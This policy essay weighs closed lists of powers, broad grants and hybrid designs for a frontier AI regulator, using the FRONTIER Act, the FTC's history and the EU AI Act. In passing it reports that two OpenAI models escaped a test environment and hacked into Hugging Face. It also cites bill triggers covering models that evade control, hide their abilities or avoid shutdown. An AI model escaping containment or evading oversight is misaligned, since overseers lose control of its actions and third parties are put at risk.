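Supporters of a list can answer with duties and deadlines, and the FRONTIER Act has both. It requires rules on three of its subjects within 180 days, so anyone can check on day 181 whether those rules exist. The later reviews are a weaker safeguard. The Under Secretary must review the framework rules every year, but has to update them only after deciding that an update is necessary or appropriate.

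The bill attaches no consequence to a missed deadline. Someone would have to sue, and a court would most likely set another date. Duties that apply without any action by the regulator offer more protection. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, large developers must publish a framework and follow it from one year after enactment. This duty applies even if the Under Secretary has written no rules, because section 4 states what a framework must cover.

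Independent verification has no such backstop. The largest developers must hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients, but the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. The Under Secretary could write the licensing rules on time, license nobody, and still meet every deadline, and no company would ever have to undergo an assessment. Similarly, state attorneys general can sue for penalties under the main transparency duties only after signing up to receive reports, and they sign up under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" make. If the Under Secretary never made them, the states might have no clear way to enforce the Act. A better draft would set a deadline for each of these steps and say what happens if it is missed. For example, it could let states sign up with a simple letter.

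Duties and deadlines answer the objection that a closed list permits inaction. But Congress could attach the same deadlines to a broad grant, although it would still have to name the rules it wanted. So they don't show that a closed list is better than a broad grant with a few compulsory rules.

### An office in one line

A regulator can also fail to act because it has no staff. By August 2026, critics had noticed that the bill contains little about the office that would carry it out. The *FRONTIER Act* provides for the office only in one line of its definitions, which requires the Secretary of Commerce to appoint the Under Secretary. No section sets up an office or authorises money for one. The Under Secretary may charge developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not need the Senate's approval, so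 elected members would have no say in who holds the powers they had listed.

The Under Secretary would have only 180 days to hire staff, write three sets of rules, publish them in draft, consider the comments and issue final versions. Public comment periods alone commonly last 30 to 60 days. The office would also have to set up two confidential channels for reports from developers by the same deadline. After that, it would review every incident report developers file, license the verifiers and receive their assessments at least every six months, settle disputes over redactions, and advise the Secretary on emergency orders against dangerous models.

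According to King, the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year until fiscal 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that develops ways of testing AI models. The FRONTIER Act includes neither the money nor the centre. King believes Congress should fund the centre separately, for its measurement work, and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

Defenders of the bill can reasonably reply that Congress normally provides money through separate spending Acts, and that a committee could add a proper section on the office before any vote. A broad grant can be just as short of money, and a list has the advantage of letting Congress estimate the cost of each task. Still, a single revision removed both the unwanted breadth and the funding. One bill cannot show whether the bargaining that produces a narrow list also tends to produce an underfunded regulator,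 but if it does, the claim that a closed list can pass becomes a weaker argument for one.

### Lists for regulators that already exist

A legislature could assign listed AI subjects to regulators that already have staff instead of creating a new office. Britain looks like a natural place for this, since it has many regulators and no AI Act. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 did not include an AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

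Official reports from later that year describe a less orderly system. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, found that many regulators deal with some AI harms, no single body co-ordinates these regulators, and the law is "patchy and confused". In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, is not a regulator and relies on companies to co-operate.

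That committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of power to demand access to a model or halt its release. Someone drafting a list of powers could start from those ten. But the committee also raised the possibility of a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and thought regulation would have to become more flexible, so it can't be counted as supporting closed lists.

Two government bills touch on the subject. The Regulating for Growth Bill would strengthen regulators' duty to support growth and provide for "sandboxes", or trials under relaxed rules, according to the government briefing quoted in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026). Neither the duty nor the sandboxes amount to a list of AI subjects. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may matter more. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*,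 a statement on 12 October, that the government would consider how that bill could better protect essential services.

A week later the government proposed an amendment on AI. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that it would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies and require tests of their models. Smith also objects that it came at the last real stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. If Smith's description of the powers is accurate, Britain's first power over frontier developers would be close to a broad grant, and the Lords committee's complaint about skeleton bills would apply to it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that consultation and secondary legislation would follow, so companies may not learn what the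 clause requires of them until ministers have written the rules.

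## The case for a broad grant

People who favour a broad grant think this kind of uncertainty is worth accepting, because a regulator with a closed list of powers may see a new danger and be unable to do anything about it. The longest trial of their approach is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business conduct across most of the American economy and has worked under a very general power since 1914.

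### Why Congress would not write a list

In the Act of 1914, Congress told the FTC to prevent "unfair methods of competition" and left the commission to decide what those were. A Senate committee considered listing them but decided against it after a representative of the Illinois Manufacturers' Association pointed out that "there were too many unfair practices to define", and that if Congress wrote 20 of them into the law, people could invent others. The report on the final text said that "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field" and that if Congress banned every practice it knew of, it would have to start again at once. The Supreme Court quoted both passages in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972) to show that Congress had meant the power to be broad.

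Some scholars read the history differently. The Mercatus Center's *Unfair Methods of Competition under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act* includes Gregory Werden's argument that members of Congress knew the Constitution would not let them give a commission unlimited power over policy, and that they gave it modest, narrowly targeted powers. Werden could be right, but that would not justify a closed list, because even a Congress that wanted a modest commission found that it could not write down what the commission should forbid.

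The reports of 1914 treated two problems as one. Some new practices just appear, as the scooters did. Others exist because of the list, since a firm that knows exactly what the law forbids can design a practice that falls just outside it. A general power covers both. In the early 1930s a confectioner, Keppel, sold penny sweets in packs, a few of which held extra sweets and prizes. Children settled for fewer and worse sweets in the hope of winning. The practice broke no antitrust law, and it is hard to imagine anyone listing it in 1914. The FTC ordered Keppel to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1934.

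Listed powers can leave gaps in the regulation of frontier AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that developers cannot readily predict what a frontier model will be able to do, and may not know even after they have trained it. A list of dangers written before training could therefore miss the one that matters. A list of covered models can also leave gaps. If a law applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, a developer who gets the same abilities from less computing is outside it, whether or not the developer meant to avoid the law.

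The same paper describes US export restrictions on supercomputers in the 1990s. The rules defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to keep raising it. Eventually the measure stopped meaning much, which left the controls ineffective for several years. Officials had the power to change the threshold but still fell behind. A broad grant lets a regulator keep its rules current, but officials still have to update them in time.

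American chemicals law deals with unknown dangers by listing the familiar substances and covering everything else. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of chemicals that companies have made in the country, and anyone who wants to make one that isn't on it must go to the agency first. A similar law for AI would apply to each model until regulators understood its abilities. Someone would have to decide when they understood it well enough, which is harder than checking whether a chemical is on a list.

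### Who knows enough, and who comes back

Supporters of a broad grant also say that the people who understand a subject should write its rules. Staff at a specialist agency can spend years on one field, while a congressional office has to cover every area of policy. This argument is weaker for AI than for most industries, because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that a government evaluator would need access to models, up-to-date testing methods and some of the developers' own staff, and that the US government now has none of these. A new regulator would know less than the firms it regulated, but it would presumably still know more than Congress and could learn faster.

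The other worry is that a legislature that leaves something off the list may take years to add it. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could act only against practices that hurt a company's competitors, however badly they treated customers. The Court wrote that Congress would have to provide any broader protection the public needed. Congress did so in 1938, when it also banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Court itself had loosened the ruling by then in the Keppel decision, so consumers did not go wholly unprotected for seven years. Later in the FTC's history, Congress once took even longer to act, but it also acted quickly when it was angry.

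### Sixteen proceedings in sixteen months

The 1914 Act plainly let the FTC order one company to stop doing something. It was much less clear whether the Act also let the commission make general rules, and for nearly five decades the commission made them only when another statute told it to. Walters (2022) recounts in *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss* that the FTC claimed a general rule-making power under a loosely worded clause in 1962 and opened 35 proceedings over the next 12 years. A federal appeals court accepted the claim in 1973. In January 1975 Congress settled the matter for consumer protection with the Magnuson-Moss Act, which let the FTC make rules that "define with specificity" which acts are unfair or deceptive, after hearings with a limited right to cross-examine.

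Within 16 months the FTC had begun 16 rule-making proceedings, and it added four more by 1978. The one that made the agency famous proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that an advertisement is meant to sell them something, and to ban television advertisements for very sugary products to those aged about eight to eleven. Westen, who ran the proceeding, recalls this plan in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*.

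The Washington Post accused the FTC of trying to become "a great national nanny". Businesses spent $30 million on a campaign to stop it. Members of Congress held hostile hearings, attached conditions to its funding and, in May 1980, let that funding lapse, so staff had to begin shutting the agency down.

The *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* became law later that month. It barred the FTC from basing its children's advertising rule on unfairness, although the commission could still have tried to show that the advertising was deceptive. It also stopped the commission from using its Magnuson-Moss power to make rules about industry standards and certification. For three budget years, the FTC could not spend money on starting any new rule that would restrict advertising as unfair. The commission had to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice before proposing a rule,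 and the two chambers could together veto a finished one. President Carter, in *Statement on Signing H.R. 2313* (1980), called the veto "unwise and unconstitutional" but signed the act because "the very existence of this agency is at stake". The Supreme Court later ruled against such vetoes.

In December the FTC's five commissioners wrote to two senators to explain how they would use the word "unfair" from then on. They still defended the 1914 decision not to list unfair practices, since any list would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. But they promised to act mainly against practices that injured consumers, and only where the injury was substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. They also gave up the idea that they could ban a practice merely for being immoral or unscrupulous, and said they had never relied on that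 alone.

Congress put this test into law in the *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994*. The Act also stopped the FTC from treating public policy as the main reason for calling a practice unfair, and allowed it to propose rules only against practices it had reason to think were "prevalent". Eighty years after its first decision, and after a bitter dispute, Congress still kept the general word instead of writing a list, though it defined the word more tightly and restricted rule-making on a few subjects.

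### What each side can take from the FTC

Beales, who directed the FTC's consumer protection work when he gave his account in 2003, thinks the commission caused its own trouble. Its rules in the 1970s often lacked evidence and could depend on a commissioner's personal values. One proposal would have made advertisers of medicines use the exact words that another agency required on the label, though no one had asked whether different words hurt customers. Michael Pertschuk, then the chairman, suggested using the power against tax evasion, pollution and the employment of illegal immigrants. Supporters of closed lists can cite this record as a strong example of overreach.

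Others blame the people who fought the rules. Herrine (2021) argues in *The Folklore of Unfairness* that the 1970s rules were quite popular and that the businesses whose profits they threatened organised the backlash. Walters adds that the 1980 Act left few lasting limits on the FTC's power, and that the officials who took over under President Reagan chose not to use it. By 2022 the power to write new consumer protection rules had gone almost unused for 38 years.

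The two camps agree more than their tone suggests. Beales also thinks the FTC became too timid, and complains that in the 1990s it strained the meaning of "deceptive" to avoid calling anything unfair. Both camps therefore accept that a very broad power produced a burst of activity and then a long period of neglect, while the statute's wording changed far less than the commission's behaviour.

Defenders can fairly point to what the FTC achieved, without having to go back to Congress, when officials did use its power over "unfair" practices. A 1984 rule banned several harsh terms in consumer loans, including one by which borrowers gave up their right to defend themselves in court. Two years later the FTC acted against Orkin, a pest control company that had promised customers a fixed annual fee for life and then raised it on 207,000 contracts. Each customer lost only about seven dollars a year,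 but the company gained more than $7.5 million. In the late 1990s the FTC used the same power against companies that added bogus charges to telephone bills.

Critics can fairly say that one unpopular proposal put the rest of the FTC's work at risk. Under a closed list that left out children's advertising, the FTC could never have started that proceeding, and Congress might have left its other work alone. An AI regulator with a broad grant would face the same danger if it moved from catastrophic risks into the political opinions of chatbots. But Congress did not reauthorise the FTC for 14 years after 1980, according to Beales, and an agency that needed Congress to add to its list of powers during those years would probably have waited a long time.

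The limits that Congress eventually chose would not all suit AI. Almost any regulator can reasonably ask whether a practice does more harm than good, and the FRONTIER Act would hold the largest developers to a broadly similar standard. But a rule that the regulator must wait until a practice is prevalent, which makes sense for pest control contracts, makes very little sense for a model that can help somebody make a pathogen. The FTC could usually let some people lose a little money while it gathered evidence, so its record is a weaker guide to dangers where even the first case is a disaster.

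### Who wants a powerful AI authority

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is among the clearest recent calls for a powerful regulator. It observes that in June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the release of some of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold one back, which amounted to a licensing scheme without a licensing law. ARI wants Congress to pass such a law. Under its plan "the final authority to set and enforce standards must be the government", and officials would have a clear procedure to "prohibit, restrict, or pause" the deployment of a model that broke the standards or put the public at substantial risk.

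Two companies that such a regulator would oversee have also published plans for AI regulation. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, which Khan goes through clause by clause, calls for institutions that can "learn, experiment, incorporate new evidence, and update standards over time". Under this plan, the government would test models before release but could not block their release. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, uses aviation safety as its example. In Khan's summary, it would let the government "block or reverse deployments that fail" its tests.

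None of these plans is a purely broad grant, which would let the regulator make any rule that serves safety. ARI insists on "a rules-based approach" and does not want penalties to depend on political whims. It names cybersecurity, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction as the areas with a clear national security link, and would leave the states free to legislate on everything else. OpenAI's plan is limited to a similar set of dangers. The plans call for strong powers more than for an unlimited range of subjects. The park warden would have that kind of authority if he could close the whole park, but only because of fire.

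Khan argues that an "adaptive" institution, to use OpenAI's word, is a discretionary one. A body that keeps rewriting its own standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best, and in AI this will usually be the companies. Khan would require the regulator to use notice-and-comment rulemaking and give reasons for each change. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its model-testing duties, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend on the term. Defining such terms later can take years. Four years after Congress told officials to collect reports of serious cyberattacks on essential services, they had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

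### Canada's high-impact systems

Canada came closest to passing an AI law of this kind. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. It would have placed duties on the people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, with officials defining "high-impact" in regulations after the bill passed. Critics objected that members of Parliament would be voting on duties without knowing who had to carry them out. The Lords committee makes a similar complaint about skeleton bills.

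In late 2023 the government conceded some ground and proposed naming seven classes of system, including those used in hiring and health care. The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued in January 2025, and it lapsed with all other unfinished government bills. Its failure is weak evidence about how to word a statute, because the prime minister's resignation played a part and the bill's privacy provisions were also contentious. But leaving a central term open did not save time. After more than two and a half years, Canada had neither the Act nor the regulations, and ministers had meanwhile started writing a list.

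### How a broad grant shrinks in court

In the United States, a grant that looks broad in the statute can turn out to be narrow in court. In 1920, within six years of the FTC's creation, the Supreme Court held that "unfair" covered only conduct already regarded as a threat to competition, or as immoral because it involved things like fraud or oppression. That turned an open-ended word into something like a list of old wrongs, and the Court did not fully abandon the idea until the case about the sweets. For four decades the FTC also used one section of its Act to make companies pay back money they had taken from consumers. In 2021 the Court ruled that the section had never allowed this, and the commission dropped a claim for nearly $500 million against a drug company.

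A challenger to a new AI regulator would have three main arguments. The most drastic is that Congress has unconstitutionally given away its power to make law. Courts reject this argument as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and they have accepted principles as vague as "generally fair and equitable". The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025, the Court kept the test by six votes to three and upheld the way the Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecoms companies to subsidise telephone and internet service. A grant of power to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models would very likely pass, though the Court expects more guidance when the power is greater, and the three dissenters wanted a stricter rule.

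The major questions doctrine is more of a threat. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic or political significance, and the Court first applied it by name in 2022, against an EPA rule on power plants. *Legal Considerations* gives an example. Congress gives a Commerce Department bureau power to set "the set of technical conditions" that make a model a frontier model, and the bureau does this with a computing threshold. Ten years later, a new kind of system reaches dangerous abilities on very little computing, so the bureau adds a test of what a model can do. The statute's words seem to allow this, but the change would bring a large new industry under a licensing scheme, and a sceptical court could say that Congress had never clearly agreed to that. The regulator would then lack power in the kind of case for which Congress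 had made the grant broad.

*Loper Bright*, decided in 2024, affects smaller disputes. Before then, courts accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2011, a court let the Department of Energy treat motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors", although manufacturers said anything above one horsepower was too big. A judge today would decide for herself which reading was better. Agencies know this, and may regulate more cautiously, or not at all, to avoid a lawsuit.

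In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs on them, so courts can read general wording narrowly for a president as well as for an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that on 29 June the Court decided, six to three, that the president may remove FTC commissioners without showing cause. When Congress gave the FTC its wide power, it also gave the commissioners some protection from the president. A senator defending the agency in the Congressional Record in 1980 treated its mandate and its independence as parts of the same design. Congress can probably no longer offer that combination to an AI commission, so anyone who supports a broad grant because experts will use it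 has to consider that the president can dismiss them.

### Saying it clearly

The usual reply is that Congress can supply the clear words courts are asking for. Even under *Loper Bright*, a statute may expressly authorize an agency to define a term. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, recommends that the law creating an AI agency "expressly empower it to interpret any ambiguities in the law" and to resolve major questions. The institute admits that this is not foolproof. A court might decide that such a broad clause delegates too much power and strike it down under the older nondelegation doctrine.

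Congress therefore has to avoid making the grant too narrow or too broad. If it authorises only updates to a computing threshold, the regulator may be unable to switch to a better measure, but an unlimited grant is easier to challenge in court. Congress has wide discretion between these extremes, particularly since *Consumers' Research* left the lenient test for delegation in place. Britain has even more, because its courts cannot strike down an Act for delegating too much.

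The wording needs to make clear that the power covers things nobody foresaw. If the town council writes that the warden "may make any rule that keeps visitors safe", a scooter company can argue that the council was thinking of dogs and bicycles. If the council adds "including rules about things that nobody had brought to the park when we passed this bylaw", the company has very little left to argue. The council should still state the most drastic thing the warden may do. A judge who accepts that the bylaw covers scooters may doubt that it lets the warden shut the park for a year. A judge may likewise doubt that an AI statute lets the regulator order the withdrawal of a model that millions of people use. If Congress wants the regulator to have that power, it should say so in the Act.

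## The case for designs in between

A council that wants neither a closed list nor a general safety power has other options. It can let officials add to the list, give the warden authority over everything except a few named subjects, or keep the list short and let the warden close part of the park for a few weeks in an emergency. Each option has some counterpart in AI law or in a serious proposal.

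### A list that officials can extend

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Companies that supply a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data and keep technical documentation, among other duties. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment area, for example, includes software that sifts job applications.

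This looks a lot like the Welsh list. The areas correspond to fields and the uses to matters, and officials can add a use without new legislation. Under the current text of the Act's *Article 7*, reprinted at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use if the system is meant for one of the eight areas and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. To judge the threat, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how far the system acts on its own, how much harm it has done or could do, whether people can avoid it, and whether anyone can undo its effects. The Commission may also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not lower the overall level of protection.

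Under Article 97, the Commission sends each addition to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can block it within three months, or extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the addition takes effect. The Commission holds the power to add uses for five years from August 2024, and the term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before it ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, although uses already added would stay on the list. These terms come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

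The best argument for this design is that legislators keep the decisions they care most about. They choose the areas and the test for adding to them, and they can block an addition they dislike without having to spend time approving the others. In the EU an addition takes effect unless legislators object, whereas a Welsh order needed their approval. The US Congress could not copy the EU's veto, because the Supreme Court has ruled out vetoes like the one Congress gave itself over the FTC in 1980. Congress would have to pass a bill to stop an addition, and the president could veto that bill.

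The Commission's power differs from the Welsh one in two ways. First, section 95 of the Welsh statute, *Legislative competence* (2011), allowed an order to add a whole new field, but the Commission can add entries only within the existing areas of Annex III. Second, a Welsh matter let the Assembly write new law on a subject, while a new entry in Annex III brings more systems under requirements that legislators have already written. The Commission therefore gains much less from an addition than the Assembly did, which may be why legislators were content with a veto.

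### An unused power

There is no sign that the European Commission has ever used its power to add to Annex III. It must review the list every year, and its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May and proposed no additions. Officials examined 3,791 incidents from a public database, covering January 2024 to May 2025. Very roughly a tenth seemed to belong to one of Annex III's eight areas, and a "considerable number" of those did not clearly match any listed use. Many concerned political disinformation, often with faked videos. These fit the area of democratic processes, but the use listed there concerns systems meant to influence how people vote, and it is unclear how many of the fakes that covers.

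Chatbots that offer emotional support were another awkward case. A chatbot that counts as a medical device has to meet the EU's rules on medical devices, but most others don't fall under any use listed in Annex III. The Commission decided to monitor them and collect evidence. It took the same approach to software that helps public authorities decide who gets a firearms licence.

The Commission had reasonable grounds for waiting. The requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply, its classification guidelines were unfinished, and many member states thought changes premature. The amending law has since moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a use added now would impose no duties until then. Article 7 is in the part of the Act that the law postponed, so the Commission arguably cannot use the power yet. If so, only 20 months of the power's first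 five-year term will remain when the Commission can start using it.

When the European Union amended the Act, it left Article 7 and the uses in Annex III unchanged. It gave the Commission two new delegated powers on technical points and withdrew a few minor powers, including one to prescribe a template for monitoring plans. But Parliament and the Council added two entries to the list of banned uses, which only legislation can change. The new entries cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission's review had found that the existing bans covered neither. The presidents of the two institutions signed the amending law seven weeks after the review, and the new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

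So the EU added to the closed part of its law in 2026 but not to the extendable part. That is weak evidence against extendable lists, because the requirements for Annex III were not in force and the closed part grew quickly partly through luck. The Commission had proposed the amending law in November 2025 to simplify the Act, so legislators already had a suitable bill. The Welsh Assembly gained powers through UK Acts in much the same way.

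The main weakness of the EU's version is that the Commission can add uses of AI only within the areas already listed in Annex III. Biological weapons are not one of those areas, so the Commission could not add a use of AI that helps people make them, however dangerous it was. The Act covers the largest general-purpose models under separate rules, including a computing threshold that the Commission can adjust. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, a page reprinting the Act's timetable for reviews, the Commission does not have to report on whether the Act needs new areas until August 2028, and then only every four years.

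The test for additions could also cause delay. The Commission reads it as requiring "a demonstrable and comparable risk", and it rejected a suggestion about self-study software partly because it could find no incidents. That seems right for study aids, but it would be a mistake to apply the same reasoning to dangers where the first incident could kill thousands of people. The criteria do allow the Commission to count harm that has not happened yet.

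### Everything except a few subjects

Under reserved powers, the regulator would not have to ask for power over a new subject, because it would already have it. But a regulator can't have reserved powers in quite the way that a parliament can. Since 2018 the Welsh legislature has had power over every subject not held back, and nobody would give an AI office that much. The office needs an outer boundary, such as "the safety of AI models", which makes the design a broad grant with some subjects cut out.

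The case for an exclusion list is that legislators can probably predict which rules would cause an uproar, even though they cannot predict AI's next dangerous ability. Congress ended up with something similar for the FTC in 1980, when it removed a few subjects from the agency's authority and left its general power in place. But an exclusion list also needs some foresight, since nobody could have excluded television advertising when the FTC was created in 1914.

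An exclusion list for an AI regulator might read as follows. The regulator may make any rule about the safety of AI models, except a rule about:

1. opinions that a model expresses on politics, religion or morals;
2. information that people can already find in much the same form without an AI model;
3. lawful activities of the government;
4. products that another regulator already approves, such as medical devices;
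5. research and testing that a company does before it releases a model.

The exclusions for public information and government activity follow the FRONTIER Act, which leaves both out of its definition of catastrophic risk. All five exclusions look reasonable on a first reading.

A regulator with these powers could immediately write rules for the chatbots that the Commission is still monitoring, as long as a user's mental health counts as safety. But a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, so the AI regulator would have no power over it unless the company sold it for "wellbeing" instead. The company could therefore choose its regulator by rewriting its advertisements. The exclusion for opinions also causes problems. A chatbot might tell a grieving man that he will see his wife again after death. That is a religious opinion that many people would find comforting, but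 it could be very dangerous to tell someone who is thinking of suicide.

The second case is an accident during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The exclusion for research and testing, which legislators intended to leave researchers alone, would stop the regulator from making rules about how companies isolate models during tests. This would leave a gap at one of the most dangerous points in a model's life.

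Legislators could narrow the exclusion to research "that cannot harm anyone outside the company". But the regulator would have to decide which research is harmless, and the exclusion would cover very little. The EU's AI Act also has exemptions for research, and a document on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments exchange papers, records that people who had to apply them wanted guidance on how they work in practice.

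The EU's amending law has a better model for exclusions, although it concerns supervision and gives no power to make rules. It puts the EU's AI Office in sole charge of supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It then lists exceptions that national authorities supervise instead, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems that banks or border authorities provide. The exclusion for medical devices in the list above also leaves the subject to another authority, and it does little harm to safety, apart from disputes over where the boundary lies. The exclusion for research and testing leaves nobody responsible for those activities. Before voting on any exclusion, a legislature could ask who will deal with the subject if the regulator can't.

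### A short list with an emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary make rules on only five subjects, but section 8 adds a separate power for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop all work on a model or do something narrower, such as barring certain customers or requiring particular safeguards. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The private verifiers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the summary from Congresswoman Trahan's office.

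Suppose the Secretary serves an order on 1 March. If both sides use nearly all the time they have, the limits in the US House of Representatives text produce this timetable:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 4 March | Last day to send four congressional committees a copy |
| 11 March | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
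| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional order would lapse |
| 13 July | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement that the danger exists. The Secretary must normally warn the company first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, but can skip these steps by explaining in writing why there is no time. A final order needs a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. It also needs a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who publishes no methods never has to prepare an assessment. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

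At the hearing, the company may see the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary also decides the result. Congress hears about every order within three days but can cancel one only by passing a law. The Secretary must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones.

A company that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defies one faces up to ten years in prison. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not use them to get around it.

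This design is attractive because it lets the government act against an urgent danger before anyone has written a rule about it, while keeping the long-term power to make rules narrow. Section 8 would also limit the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other attempt. The Trump administration restricted some of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without a procedure of this kind. Under the bill, it would have to give its reasons in writing and observe time limits.

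However, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's position under the Act, is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court would ever consider whether the danger was real. An official who wanted to punish a company for its politics could therefore delay a release by up to 45 days. The official could not do it again on the same facts, but six weeks is a long time for a company whose competitors release new models every few months. One of the main reasons for a closed list was to prevent officials from punishing companies in this way, and the emergency power partly restores their ability to do so.

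### What counts as an emergency

Section 8 is also narrower than the word "emergency" suggests, because the definition of catastrophic risk contains another list. The model must pose a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that harms its users one at a time would probably never qualify, however many it harmed. The escape from OpenAI's tests comes closer because the models evaded control, but the Secretary would still have had to find a risk of harm on that scale.

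Every frontier developer, large or small, would be subject to emergency orders, but only for models above the bill's computing threshold. The Under Secretary cannot lower that threshold, so a model that reached the same dangerous abilities with less computing would fall outside both the ordinary rules and the emergency power until Congress changed the Act.

A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set a lower threshold. Politico lists its possible triggers as ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, a loss of control, or a model's attempts to hide its abilities or avoid a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to act. A lower threshold covers more real dangers but also more false alarms, and it gives an official with bad motives more pretexts to use the power.

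### Three days or forty-five

In August 2026 ARI, which had called for a powerful federal regulator, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a detailed blueprint that would bring in the courts much sooner. Named senior officials could order a halt to a model's development or use, or the recall of one already in use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or about to happen.

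ARI calls this authority "residual" because it is for dangers that the ordinary standards don't yet cover. ARI's plan requires the government to prove its case to a judge, whereas under section 8 the company has to sue to challenge an order. The judge can then overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful, which is usually hard to show. ARI's version protects better against a dishonest official, but it gives an honest one only three days to prepare a court case about a model that government experts may have first examined that week. A slow court could also let the order lapse while the danger remained. A legislature could compromise by giving the government a week or two, though any number is a guess about how fast officials and judges can work.

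The rest of the blueprint resembles an extendable list. Developers would have to cover five kinds of risk in their safety plans: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The regulator could add to these but not remove any. Unlike the European Commission, it could add a whole new area. It would also regularly review and adjust the computing threshold, and ARI would like it eventually to define frontier models by what they can do.

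The regulator would set and update minimum standards for each risk, but could never lower them below a level already set. ARI would allow technical requirements to become lighter as safety research improves, provided that the public is no less safe than before. The rule against lowering standards responds to companies that rewrite their own safety commitments at will, and it would also stop a captured regulator from quietly weakening the standards. The FRONTIER Act also has a one-way rule, on thresholds, but that rule favours the industry.

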